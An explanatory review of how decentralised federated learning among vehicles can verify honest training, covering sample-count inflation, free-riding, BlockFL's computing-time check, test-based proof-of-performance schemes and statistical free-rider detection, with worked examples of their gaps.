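# Verifying honest training in decentralised federated learning: incentive schemes, proof-of-learning and verifiable computation

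## Federated learning among vehicles and the claims a participant makes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues designed the method at Google for phones (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016), so that keyboard and photo software could learn from what people typed and photographed without copying that material to a data centre.

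Federated learning suits cars for reasons of bandwidth as well as privacy. An autonomous vehicle can produce 20 to 40 terabytes of sensor data a day, but a 5G connection may carry only about 4 megabits a second for each vehicle (Cherukuri, Sha and Huang, *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025). At that speed, a day's data would take more than a year to upload, while a 200-megabyte model would take about seven minutes.

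Federated learning among vehicles is less advanced in practice than in theory. Cherukuri and colleagues simulated their fleet on a data-centre processor, and Solooki's *From Pilot to Production*, a conference abstract from a company that sells federated learning software, places most transport projects at the pilot stage. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes a system with more than a year in production, but its only two participants are data-centre training systems used by the company's own driving team. A company that runs both participants has little reason to doubt either. Doubt arises when the cars belong to different owners and when taking part earns money.

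### One round of training

A fleet of vehicles might train a perception model, which finds and labels cars, pedestrians and signs in camera images. Each training round has four steps.

1. The server picks a group of vehicles and sends each one the current shared model, which is a long list of numbers called weights.
2. Each vehicle trains its copy on its own images. It takes a small batch, measures how wrong the model's answers are, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent.
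3. Each vehicle sends back its update, meaning the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received, along with the number of images it trained on.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the shared model, and starts the next round.

The averaging rule in step 4 is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from vehicle $k$, $n_k$ is the number of samples that vehicle reports, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ vehicles in the round. McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the trained models, which is equivalent because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one. The goal is a low average error over all the fleet's images, so a vehicle with ten times the images should have ten times the weight.

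The server need not be one central machine. In the vehicle systems surveyed in *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a roadside unit often does the averaging. The fully decentralised variants have no server, and each vehicle averages the models its neighbours send.

### The tenth vehicle

Nothing in the formula checks $n_k$. The number arrives with the update, and the server uses it.

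Suppose a fleet has ten vehicles, nine with 1,000 images each and the tenth with 100. If all report honestly, the tenth vehicle has about 1.1% of the weight in the average (100 of 9,100 samples), and each of the others has about 11%. If whoever controls the tenth vehicle's software reports 9,000 images instead, the reported total becomes 18,000, the tenth vehicle's weight rises to 50%, and each honest vehicle's weight falls to 5.6%. Each of the tenth vehicle's 100 images then counts ninety times as much as an image from any other vehicle. If the fleet pays by the sample, the tenth vehicle also earns ninety times what it would have earned by reporting honestly.

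Much milder lies also reduce accuracy. In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 participants, drew ten for each round, and had one participant report three times its true data count. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the shared model's accuracy fell by 2.58% with FedAvg and by 3.2% to 3.79% with three of its variants.

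Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested a case closer to that of the tenth vehicle. They gave honest participants 2,500 images and cheats 100, and weighted all twenty participants equally, as if the cheats had also reported 2,500. With eight cheats among the twenty, accuracy fell by 20%, although the server was running one of two defences that discard updates lying far from the rest. Under the same defences, two well-known forms of sabotage, training on wrong labels and reversing the direction of the update, reduced accuracy by only 2% to 5%. Shi and colleagues chose the modest lie because a participant that claims far more data than everyone else attracts attention and may have to justify itself. By that reasoning, the tenth vehicle would do better to claim 1,000 than 9,000, since it would look like the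 others and still have 10% of the weight in the average, nine times its due.

One response is to ignore the reported sample counts. Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, gives every participant the same weight, arguing that a server can hardly verify the counts in practice. However, the tenth vehicle then gets its 10% without lying. Equal weights also reward registering more than once. If the tenth vehicle signs up under nine names, it holds nine of eighteen shares, which is again 50%.

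### How free-riding works, and why it does not show

A participant that inflates its count has still done some training, but a free-rider takes the shared model or the reward without doing the training it claims. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the idea and explained that someone with no data has a reason to make up an update if participants receive payment or access to the finished model.

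The simplest way to free-ride is to return the shared model unchanged, which Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, call plain free-riding. The update is then zero, and if it carries half the weight, the shared model moves only half as far in that round as the honest vehicles would have moved it. A server can detect this by checking for zeros, so Fraboni and colleagues also studied a disguised version that adds random noise of about the size that real training would produce. A free-rider can also subtract the previous shared model from the current one and submit the difference, passing off the fleet's earlier progress as new work. A vehicle with real data can run only a few training steps, or train honestly for some rounds and then stop. Nakamura calls a participant that changes its behaviour in this way a dynamic free-rider,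 and points to ordinary causes such as having less computing power available or new priorities.

The server cannot easily detect any of this, because it has no images and so cannot repeat the training. Honest updates also differ widely, since a car that drives on motorways collects different pictures from one that drives in a city centre. An unusual update may therefore still be honest. Defences against sabotage search for updates that stand out, so they can miss a free-rider's update, which hardly differs from the shared model. Many systems also hide individual updates, because an update can leak information about the data behind it. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in which each participant adds a random mask to its update and the masks cancel out in the sum. The server gets the average and never holds a readable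 update from any one vehicle.

Free-riding is also hard to detect from the finished model. Fraboni and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions about how local training behaves, that FedAvg with free-riders still converges on average to the model that the honest participants would have reached alone. The random variation around that model grows with the number of samples the free-riders declare. In their experiments, five honest participants trained alongside one, five or 45 free-riders. Final accuracy always stayed within the range of honest runs, but training slowed, and with 45 free-riders it became extremely slow. The free-riders therefore harm honest participants mostly by making training take more rounds, which can't be seen from the final accuracy.

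A free-rider usually wants the model to turn out well, but some cheats want to ruin it. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning (2025)* distinguishes obedient participants, who follow the protocol even against their own interest, from rational ones, who deviate when they benefit from it. Frequent enough checks and large enough penalties will lead a rational cheat to train honestly, but they may not deter a saboteur.

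### Five questions about an update

An update should be included in the average only if it meets several separate conditions. Rizzini and colleagues reviewed systems in which participants support their claims with cryptographic proofs or with processors that sign a statement of the code they ran, and sorted these claims into four types. Data binding ties a submission to a dataset that the participant registered beforehand. Local training correctness means that the update came from running the declared procedure on that dataset, starting from the current shared model. Update admissibility means that the update stays within stated limits, such as on its shape or overall size. Uniqueness ties the evidence to one round, so that later reuse can be detected. They add three claims about the server: that it admitted the right updates, combined them correctly, and showed everyone the same result.

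Three of the four participant claims become questions for any verification scheme. The fourth, admissibility, does not, because it concerns form and provides too little information about training. Two further questions, whether the data are real and whether the update helps, fall outside the four claims.

| Question | What a "yes" means | Claim in Rizzini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The participant fixed its dataset in advance and cannot swap it later | Data binding |
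| Data authenticity | The dataset is real: nobody invented it, padded it with duplicates or copied it from others | None |
| Correct training | The update results from running the declared procedure on the bound data, from the current shared model | Local training correctness |
| Freshness | This participant made the update for this round and did not replay or copy it | Uniqueness |
| Usefulness | The update improves the shared model | None |

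Verifying one claim rarely establishes another, as Rizzini and colleagues explain for their own claims. An update can satisfy every admissibility rule without any training, because anyone can pick random numbers within the limits. Binding a participant to a dataset doesn't show that its update came from training on that data. The tenth vehicle can register its images, leave them unused and send noise. A proof of correct training without data binding shows that the participant ran the procedure, but not on which data.

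Binding and correct training together give a strong guarantee that the declared procedure, run on the registered data, produced this update. The tenth vehicle can meet this guarantee and fail only on authenticity. It copies each of its 100 images ninety times, registers the resulting 9,000 files, trains on all of them by the rules, and receives half the weight in the average. Rizzini and colleagues concede a similar gap, noting that an attacker can still poison the model by choosing harmful samples, committing to them and training on them correctly.

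Whether an update is useful is a separate question from whether it was trained honestly. A car could register 1,000 real photographs of the same empty car park, train on them faithfully and teach the model nothing, while another could submit a useful update copied from a neighbour. The sample count also needs protection. In the framework of Rizzini and colleagues, each car sends the count separately alongside its update, so a scheme that proves the training but does not tie the count to the dataset still lets a car misreport how many samples it used.

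### Blockchains, proof of work and commitments

Someone must record and check the claims, but a fleet with many owners may have no party that everyone trusts to do this. Many proposals for vehicles use a blockchain instead, which is a record that many computers keep jointly as a chain of blocks. The computers can add new blocks but cannot change earlier ones without others noticing. A consensus rule decides which block comes next, so no single computer has to be in charge. Some blockchains let anyone take part, while others admit only known members.

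Bitcoin, which made blockchains popular, uses proof of work as its consensus rule. Computers called miners compete by combining the contents of the new block with a guessed number and running both through a fixed scrambling function, changing the number until the result falls below a set target. This takes an enormous number of guesses, but checking a successful one takes a single calculation. The winner adds the block and collects a reward. Changing past blocks would mean redoing all that guessing.

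A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when its conditions are met, for example by paying a vehicle for each sample it reports. Such a contract would pay the tenth vehicle for 9,000 samples, because nothing on the blockchain can access the car's memory to check the claim. Rizzini and colleagues distinguish blockchains that only store a record for later inspection, and so preserve false claims along with true ones, from blockchains whose contracts check a proof before accepting an update.

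The last tool is the commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a set of data or weights without revealing it. A vehicle publishes the fingerprint of its dataset before training. If an inspector later asks to see some of the images, the vehicle cannot substitute others, because they would not match the fingerprint. Commitments are the usual means of data binding, but a vehicle can also commit to duplicate or computer-generated images, and the fingerprint would not reveal this.

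### Proof of computation and proof of performance

Proof of work uses electricity on puzzles that have no other use, and researchers have long tried to replace them with useful computation. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong et al., 2026) lists attempts based on matrix multiplication, DNA alignment, the search for prime numbers and the training of neural networks. Training looks attractive because a model is hard to train and easy to test. Evidence about training can be either a proof of computation, which shows that someone carried out the training steps, or a proof of performance, which shows that the finished model reaches a certain score.

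The name "proof-of-learning" has been used for both proofs of performance and proofs of computation. In *Proof of Learning (PoLe) (2020)*, a blockchain design, computers compete to train a requested model by any method they like, and the others judge the result by its accuracy on test data, which makes it a proof of performance. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, use the name for evidence that a party did the computation needed to reach a given set of weights, which is a proof of computation. An earlier scheme by Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, summarised in *Proof-of-Collaborative-Learning (2024)*, is also called proof-of-learning and has "trainers" submit models. *SEDULity (2025)*, another blockchain proposal, reviews several designs in which miners compete to produce the best model and classifies them as proof-of-performance.

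If the only check is a test of performance, the tenth vehicle can pass it by returning the shared model it has just received. If the only check is a proof of computation, the vehicle can still pass, but it needs more electricity. McMahan and colleagues calculate the number of local training steps by multiplying the number of passes over the data by the number of samples and dividing by the batch size. With five passes and batches of 50 images, a dataset of 9,000 images takes 900 steps and one of 100 images takes ten. The tenth vehicle can run all 900 steps by going through its 100 images 450 times, and its proof that it did the work would be genuine.

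## BlockFL: rewards per data sample, checked against computing time

*On-Device Federated Learning via Blockchain and its Latency Analysis* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposed BlockFL, one of the first designs to put federated learning on a blockchain. BlockFL pays devices for each data sample they train on and checks the claimed number of samples against the time each device spent computing. The check relies on the fact that hundreds of extra training steps take extra time, which is easier to observe than the training itself.

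The BlockFL paper identifies two problems with ordinary federated learning. A faulty server distorts every device's model, and a device with a lot of data has little reason to join unless someone pays it in proportion to its data. The paper also anticipates the problem of the tenth vehicle.

Parts of BlockFL's design reappear in BLADE-FL, a later scheme by Ma, Li and colleagues described in *When Federated Learning Meets Blockchain* (2020). BLADE-FL also lets pay rise with data size and records each device's computing time in the block.

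### One round in seven steps

In BlockFL, devices hold data and train on it, and miners check the updates and maintain the blockchain. The miners can be separate machines or randomly chosen devices. Training starts from a random model, and each round then runs as follows.

1. Each device trains the shared model on its own samples, taking as many steps as it has samples.
2. The device sends its update and its computing time to a randomly assigned miner.
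3. The miners pass the updates to one another and compare each device's sample count with its computing time. Each miner writes the updates that pass into a candidate block, until the block is full or a waiting limit expires.
4. The miners race to solve the proof-of-work puzzle.
5. The winner sends its block to the other miners, which stop guessing and add the block to their copies of the chain. Each miner confirms that it has seen no rival block. If any confirmation is missing, the round starts again from step 1.
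6. Each device downloads the new block from its miner.
7. Each device computes the new shared model itself from the updates in the block.

Because every device does its own averaging, a faulty miner spoils the result only for the devices attached to it. The averaging rule is the same as in FedAvg, so a device that inflates its sample count still gains influence over the model as well as a larger reward.

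### Two rewards and one check

A device earns a data reward from its miner, proportional to its number of samples. A miner that wins the proof-of-work race earns a mining reward from the network, proportional to the total samples of all the devices attached to it. Kim and colleagues intended the mining reward to cover what miners pay out and to encourage them to collect more updates. If the mining reward more than covers the data rewards, a miner earns more when its devices claim more samples, even though the miner is responsible for checking those claims.

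The check rests on a simple model of how long training takes:

$$T_{\text{local}} = \frac{\delta_d \, N}{f_c}$$

Here $\delta_d$ is the size of one sample in bits, $N$ is the number of samples, and $f_c$ is the processor's clock speed. The simulations used samples of 100 kilobits and a 1 GHz processor, which gives 0.1 milliseconds per sample. The formula assumes one clock cycle per bit, but a network that recognises pedestrians would need far more. Ma and colleagues use a more general version, in which the number of cycles per sample replaces the sample's size. In both versions, time grows in proportion to the number of samples, and an update passes if its reported time is consistent with its reported sample count.

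At 0.1 milliseconds per sample, the tenth vehicle's 100 images take 10 milliseconds, and its claimed 9,000 images should take 900 milliseconds. If the vehicle trains honestly, reports the true time and lies only about the count, the miners will notice that the reported time is one-ninetieth of what it should be.

The vehicle could also lie about its computing time. Kim and colleagues assume the reported time is truthful and suggest securing it with Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a protected area of the processor that the rest of the computer cannot tamper with. They borrow the idea from proof of elapsed time, a consensus rule in which every computer waits for a random period and the protected area certifies only that it waited.

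### How the tenth vehicle passes

A trustworthy clock stops the tenth vehicle from inventing a time, but it has several other ways to support a claim of 9,000 images.

| What the tenth vehicle does | Time reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on its 100 images and reports the true time | 10 ms | Fails |
| Trains on its 100 images and makes up a time | 900 ms | Passes, unless the hardware secures the clock |
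| Trains on its 100 images, then idles for 890 ms | 900 ms | Passes |
| Trains on its 100 images ninety times over | 900 ms | Passes |
| Idles for 900 ms and submits random numbers | 900 ms | Passes |

In the last three rows, the claim is false even though the clock is accurate. Elapsed time cannot show whether the images were distinct, or whether the processor was training at all. Running the training program itself inside the protected area, as later systems did, would be a much stronger safeguard, but BlockFL uses the hardware only to get a trustworthy time.

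In this model, the tenth vehicle gives up less than a second of processor time per round to cheat, and receives ninety times its honest pay.

Miners can limit the exaggeration by setting a deadline. If it allows just enough time for an honest vehicle to train on 1,000 images, a claim of 9,000 arrives too late. But a vehicle can still idle for 90 milliseconds, submit a claim of 1,000 on time, and earn ten times the honest rate.

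The check can also give wrong results for honest vehicles. The simulations gave every device the same clock speed, but a real fleet has many kinds of processor, some busy with other work. A miner that does not know a vehicle's clock speed cannot tell whether it has a slow chip or more data. The miner would need a separate rate for each processor model, and a vehicle could then gain by running its chip slowly.

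A device can also pass the computing-time check by copying. A BlockFL block stores each device's update separately, so a device can take another's update from the last block, wait about as long as training would take and submit the update as its own. Ma and colleagues call participants that do this lazy clients. In BLADE-FL every participant both trains and mines, so a lazy client saves computing power on training and can use it to improve its chances in the mining race. *Blockchain Assisted Decentralized Federated Learning (BLADE-FL)* (2021) models a lazy client as copying an uploaded model and adding random noise to hide the copying.

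Ma and colleagues propose a watermark to detect copied updates. Before sharing its update, each participant adds a long pseudo-random sequence that only it knows. It then measures how strongly every other update correlates with that sequence. A high correlation reveals a copy, even if the copier has added noise, and the victim can publish the sequence so that others can confirm the copying. The watermark would not catch a vehicle that makes up an update from scratch.

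*Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes BlockFL's check as a way to find devices that avoid training. The check finds a device that skips training and truthfully reports its short computing time, but a cheating device has no reason to report that time truthfully.

### What proof of work secures

Proof of work does not solve this problem, because it only makes the chain hard to rewrite. When Kim and colleagues simulated a malicious miner trying to build a longer chain than the honest miners, its chance of success fell to zero once the honest miners had added a few blocks. But the tenth vehicle does not need to rewrite the chain. Its false claim of 9,000 images enters the block in the normal way, and proof of work then protects it like any other record.

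Adding more miners does not help either, because miners that compare the same sample count with the same computing time will reach the same answer, and both numbers come from the vehicle being checked. According to *A Systematic Survey of Blockchained Federated Learning* (2021), invalid data and malicious participants remain a problem in BlockFL and similar designs on open blockchains, because their designers paid little attention to detecting misbehaviour.

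### What the simulations tested

Kim and colleagues simulated ten devices and ten miners, with 10 to 50 samples on each device, so local training took between 1 and 5 milliseconds. The model was a linear regression, and each update was only 5 kilobits. They measured how long training took and how accurate the model was. For the same number of devices, BlockFL was about as accurate as ordinary federated learning.

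They also simulated faults by giving each miner a 5% chance per round of adding random noise to the combined updates. Without faults, training took longer with ten miners than with one because the miners had more messages to exchange. With faults, training could finish sooner with ten miners, since a device whose miner had failed could recover by training with devices whose miners worked.

None of these experiments included a dishonest device. The faulty parties and the one attacker, who tried to rewrite the chain, were all miners, and devices were assumed to report their computing times truthfully. The results therefore support BlockFL's claims about robustness to faulty miners, but they don't show how well the time check catches free-riders.

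### The cost in delay

Replacing the server with proof of work adds delay. Easier puzzles produce blocks faster but increase the chance that two miners finish at nearly the same time. Some miners then add one block and some add the other, and the chain forks. Devices on the wrong branch would train from the wrong shared model, so BlockFL repeats the whole round after a fork, including the training.

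The best block rate balances the time spent on puzzles against the time lost to forks. Park, Samarakoon and colleagues (2018), in *Wireless Network Intelligence at the Edge*, a longer article by some of the same researchers, give the approximation

$$\lambda^* \approx \frac{2}{T_{bp}\left[1 + \sqrt{1 + 4N_M\left(1 + T_{wait}/T_{bp}\right)}\right]}$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the best rate for each miner, $T_{bp}$ is the longest time a block takes to reach another miner, $N_M$ is the number of miners, and $T_{wait}$ is the waiting limit before mining starts. With ten miners, a limit of 50 milliseconds and a block that takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the formula gives one block per second. If the block takes 500 milliseconds to arrive, the best rate falls to about one every two seconds. In the simulations, the delay at the calculated rate was within 1.5% of the lowest delay found by trial.

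Forks also depend on block size. In *On the Decentralization of Blockchain-enabled Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2022), simulations with larger blocks and shorter intervals between them produced more forks. The most stable setting was one block every 60 seconds with only five transactions per block, but long intervals slow training. If each round takes one second of training plus a wait of one block interval, a fleet can complete 100 rounds in ten minutes with a block every five seconds, but only nine with a block every minute.

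Blocks would be much larger in a real fleet. BlockFL's simulated block was 250 kilobits, made up of ten 5-kilobit updates and a 200-kilobit header. With the 200-megabyte model and 4-megabit connection in the figures from Cherukuri and colleagues, a block for ten vehicles would be 2 gigabytes, and each vehicle would need over an hour to download it. Ordinary federated learning sends back one averaged model, a tenth of that size, whereas BlockFL's download grows with the fleet because every vehicle receives every other vehicle's update.

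### Pokhrel and Choi's version for vehicles

Pokhrel and Choi (2020) applied this kind of design to cars in *Federated Learning With Blockchain for Autonomous Vehicles*. They had presented a shorter version in April 2020 as *A Decentralized Federated Learning Approach for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Blockchains for Internet of Vehicles* (2022), the vehicles train the model, and the miners are either cellular base stations or vehicles with powerful computers. Each vehicle keeps its best model on board so it can keep making decisions when it loses its connection.

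The main contribution is an analysis of delay over an unreliable wireless link. Pokhrel and Choi used renewal reward theory, which treats a process as repeating cycles and calculates long-run averages from the expected result and length of one cycle. Their model includes the block size, the block arrival rate, the size of the data frames sent over the air, and the number of times a vehicle may resend a lost frame. They used it to calculate the total delay from communication and consensus, and from that derived the best block arrival rate.

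Wireless conditions change as vehicles move, so a block arrival rate that suits one stretch of road may be wrong for the next. Pokhrel and Choi therefore adjust the rate while the system is running, and they prove that their method brings the system to the chosen operating point. Their numerical results and simulations concern these delays and settings.

The vehicle version does little to show whether the training was honest. According to *A Comprehensive Review on Blockchains for Internet of Vehicles*, vehicles earn rewards based on the number and usefulness of their data samples, and miners earn more when they collect more useful samples. A miner that has only an update and a sample count can't easily tell how useful the images were. *A Systematic Survey of Blockchained Federated Learning* credits the random pairing of vehicles and miners with making participants trustworthy. Random pairing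 makes it harder for a vehicle to choose a friendly miner, but an honest miner still has no way to count a vehicle's images.

The 2022 review lists no defence against poisoning (false or low-quality updates) for Pokhrel and Choi's system. The review also compares four other vehicle designs, and in two of them roadside units run each submitted model on a test set before accepting it.

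## Vehicle blockchains that test the quality of submitted models

BlockFL's miners judge an update by how long it took to compute. In several later designs, someone runs the submitted model on labelled test images and counts the correct answers, and this score is called a proof of performance. It can also replace the proof-of-work puzzle, with whoever has the best-scoring model adding the next block.

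*A Comprehensive Review on Blockchains for Internet of Vehicles* describes the usual arrangement. A task publisher, whoever wants the model, puts the task, a starting model and a test dataset on the blockchain. Vehicles download the model, train it and submit their updates. In one design for predicting traffic flow, roadside units run every submitted model on the publisher's test data and average only those that score above a threshold the publisher sets.

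### Lu and colleagues: two ledgers for a moving fleet

Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain Empowered Asynchronous Federated Learning for Secure Data Sharing*, designed a system to cope with unreliable connections. In ordinary federated learning, a round lasts until the slowest vehicle finishes. Their scheme is asynchronous, so the shared model can be updated without waiting for every vehicle. It uses two ledgers. Roadside units keep a blockchain open only to known members, and the vehicles keep a directed acyclic graph, in which entries link back to earlier ones without forming a single chain.

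According to the 2022 review, training runs as follows.

1. A vehicle takes the shared model from the blockchain and trains it.
2. It fetches models that other vehicles have made and that have already passed verification, averages them with its own, and adds the result to the graph.
3. After several repetitions, a group of delegated roadside units collects the current models from the graph and averages them into a new shared model.
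4. One delegate gathers the results into a block, and the block joins the chain after verification. The delegates take turns in this role.

The block therefore goes to the next delegate in the rotation, regardless of scores. Although the design includes verification steps, the review lists no defence against poisoning for it. Accepting late updates also makes freshness harder to check, because a replayed update can look like a late one from a slow vehicle.

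*A Systematic Literature Review on Blockchain Enabled Federated Learning Framework* (Billah, Mehedi and Anwar, 2022) summarises the evaluation by Lu and colleagues, who simulated a 1,500 by 1,000 metre area of New York. They used records of Uber pickups as vehicle positions and trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was above 90%. The vehicle positions were realistic, but recognising digits is unrelated to driving.

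### Chai and colleagues: the best model wins the block

Chai and colleagues (2020) divide the fleet into regions. In each region, roadside units keep a "ground chain" of the local vehicles' models, and base stations keep a "top chain" of the regional models. Under their consensus rule, proof of knowledge, whoever has the most accurate model proposes the next block. Roadside units check the vehicles' accuracy on a test set. Vehicles also sell their learned knowledge to one another in a market.

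The regional layout suits driving because a mountain region can keep a different model from a city's. In simulations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was more than 10% higher than with conventional federated learning. Billah and colleagues credit this gain to the learning algorithm, so it does not show how well proof of knowledge keeps out dishonest vehicles.

### BIFT and the two meanings of "proof of federated learning"

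*Bift* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the central server with a blockchain for connected and autonomous vehicles. It uses a consensus rule called proof of federated learning and the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a storage network that identifies each file by a short fingerprint. IPFS helps reduce the block sizes that burden BlockFL. In another vehicle design that uses IPFS, each model takes up 46 bytes on the chain, so ten 200-megabyte updates would need 460 bytes instead of 2 gigabytes. Anyone testing the models must still download them in full.

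*A Blockchain based Federated Learning for Message Dissemination in Vehicular Networks* (2021) uses the same name for a different rule, in which vehicles compete to relay warnings about road incidents. Billah and colleagues report that messages were delivered 65.2% faster in simulations with 100 to 300 vehicles, but that figure does not measure training. The economic analysis also assumes that every relay knows how much data each vehicle used, which is the number the tenth vehicle lies about.

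### Testing by edge servers and by other vehicles

Wang, Li and Liu (2021), in *Blockchain-Based Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks*, assign testing to edge servers (computers at places such as base stations) because vehicles have too little storage and computing power to maintain a blockchain. The task publisher sends a small test dataset to a nearby server, which passes it to the others. Each server evaluates the updates it receives, removes suspicious ones and averages the rest, using repeated medians to limit the influence of updates far from the majority. A cloud server then combines the results.

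The blockchain records each vehicle's weight in the average as the quality of its model, which determines the vehicle's share of the profits. This could favour free-riders, because an update that copies the fleet's average progress from the previous round may lie closer to the middle than an honest update from an unusual road, and so earn more.

Billah and colleagues report that backdoor attacks succeeded 9.54% of the time on MNIST. These attacks train a model to give a wrong answer when its input contains a hidden trigger. Free-riders do not plant triggers, so the result is evidence about sabotage rather than free-riding.

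Sultana, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning Approach for Vehicular Networks*, had vehicles test one another's updates and reassigned the vehicles' jobs at random each round. They simulated 20 vehicles on a cloud computer. In every round, 12 vehicles trained, five voted on the updates as validators, and three acted as miners. A vehicle whose update drew more votes against than for received no reward, and the others would blacklist it if this happened several rounds in a row. The winning block was the one with the highest total rewards.

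Three of the 20 vehicles were malicious and sent distorted updates. After 100 rounds on MNIST, accuracy was 91.92%, slightly below the result with no malicious vehicles. Sultana and colleagues list only these two runs. A third run with the malicious vehicles but without the voting would have shown how much the voting helped.

The published voting rule is hard to interpret. A validator votes against a submitted model if the model's accuracy on the validator's test set differs by more than 0.08 (eight percentage points) from its accuracy on the training vehicle's test set. In the experiment, every vehicle used the same MNIST test set, so the two accuracies should have been identical and no model should have failed. The software presumably compared the submitted model with something else, such as a model that the validator had trained itself.

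Zhang (2025), in *AI-Driven Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Edge Devices*, also proposes a blockchain for vehicles to avoid the weaknesses of a central server. *ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), which is not specific to vehicles, combines a directed acyclic graph with side chains and checks local models by zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. This addresses the privacy risk of letting strangers test a model, but a proof that a model scored well does not show how its owner obtained it.

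### Good scores without training

A participant can still pass most of these tests by returning the shared model unchanged. If the shared model is 90% accurate and honest training raises its accuracy to 90.4%, a threshold that tolerates a drop of several points will accept both the unchanged model and the trained one.

A stricter rule could require each submitted model to improve on the current shared model. Early in training, this would catch a vehicle that returns the shared model unchanged. Later, honest updates bring smaller improvements and some will score slightly worse than the shared model, so the rule would penalise them too. If the ledger shows each model before the round closes, a dishonest vehicle can also submit a noisy copy of a good one, as the lazy clients do in BLADE-FL.

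Even a perfect test would not show how many images a vehicle trained on. In the scheme of Sultana and colleagues, a vehicle's reward is proportional to its number of samples and its number of passes over them, a rule they adapted from BlockFL. The tenth vehicle could train on its 100 images, pass the vote and collect the reward for training on 9,000.

### Low scores for honest vehicles on unusual roads

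Vehicles collect very different data, and Chellapandi and colleagues note that a single shared model may perform poorly for individual vehicles. For the same reason, a single test set may not show how well a model works for a particular vehicle.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 images, 950 from towns and 50 from snowy mountain roads. The shared model gets 90% of the town images and 40% of the snow images right, or 875 in total. An honest vehicle that drives in the mountains trains that model on its own pictures. Its model now gets 80% of the snow images right but only 86% of the town images, because training on one kind of data weakens performance on the other.

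| Submitted model | Town images correct | Snow images correct | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, returned unchanged | 855 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 87.5% |
| Model trained honestly on mountain roads | 817 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 85.7% |

The free-rider scores 1.8 points higher than the honest vehicle. With a threshold of 87%, the fleet would accept the free-rider's model and reject the only update trained on snow. Under a rule that gives the block to the most accurate model, the mountain vehicle would almost never win.

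Regional test sets reduce this bias, but someone has to collect and label images for each region, and a region can still contain unusual vehicles. To judge every update fairly, a test set would need examples of the rare conditions that the fleet is trying to learn about, and an organisation that already had those examples would have less need of the fleet.

### Who holds the test data and who checks the testers

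If the test images are secret, vehicles must trust whoever holds them, because a dishonest publisher could choose images that favour its own vehicles, or reject good updates to avoid paying for them. If the images are public, a vehicle can cheat by training on them directly and score well without any data of its own. In the simulation by Sultana and colleagues, every vehicle had the full test set, because any vehicle might have to act as a validator.

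Testers can also free-ride. Sultana and colleagues pay a validator for each signature it checks and each vote it casts. A validator that skips the test and approves everything does little work for the same payment. Reassigning roles at random makes it harder for one dishonest vehicle to control the votes in every round, but it gives validators no reason to run the test. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their edge servers always follow the agreed procedure, although the servers may try to infer private information from the updates.

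Honest testing also takes a lot of computation and bandwidth. In the 20-vehicle simulation, five validators each tested 12 models per round, for a total of 60 tests. With 200-megabyte models and the 4-megabit-per-second connections from Cherukuri and colleagues' figures, each validator would spend about 80 minutes per round downloading models.

Finally, testers need to read each vehicle's update, which conflicts with masking methods that reveal only the sum of all updates. Some designs instead protect privacy by adding random noise to each update, but the noise can lower an honest vehicle's score. In one scheme that Billah and colleagues describe, roadside units test averages of groups of models and compare the groups. This could work with masking inside each group, but a low score would then identify only the group that contained the bad update. The scheme was evaluated on computer network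 traffic from a US Air Force dataset, where the best accuracy was 96%.

### Looking for free-riders in the statistics of their updates

In another approach, the server checks the updates for signs that no training produced them, so it needs no test images. Lin and colleagues did this with a neural network that first learns what honest updates look like. Nakamura found that this method did poorly when the data had changed since the detector was trained, which would happen often in a vehicle fleet as roads and seasons change.

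Chen and colleagues developed a method that needs no such preparation. During honest training, some weights change a lot at many steps and others hardly move. Each participant therefore keeps a table with one counter for every weight in the model's next-to-last layer. After each training step $t$, it updates the counters by this rule:

$$F_{jk} \leftarrow F_{jk} + 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \left|w_{jk}^{(t)} - w_{jk}^{(t-1)}\right| > \alpha^{(t)}$$

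Here $w_{jk}$ is a weight, $F_{jk}$ is its counter, and $\alpha^{(t)}$ is the average size of the change across the layer at that step. After 100 steps, an honest client's table contains many values between 0 and 100. A free-rider that invents its final weights in a single step has no series of updates to count, so its table usually contains only 0s and 100s. The server compares the tables and flags those that differ most from the rest.

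The method adds up the tables from all rounds, which helps against participants that never train. But it also makes dynamic free-riders harder to detect, because their honest early rounds remain in the total. When Nakamura had 30% of participants train honestly for two rounds and then stop, many of them escaped detection on MNIST until the final round.

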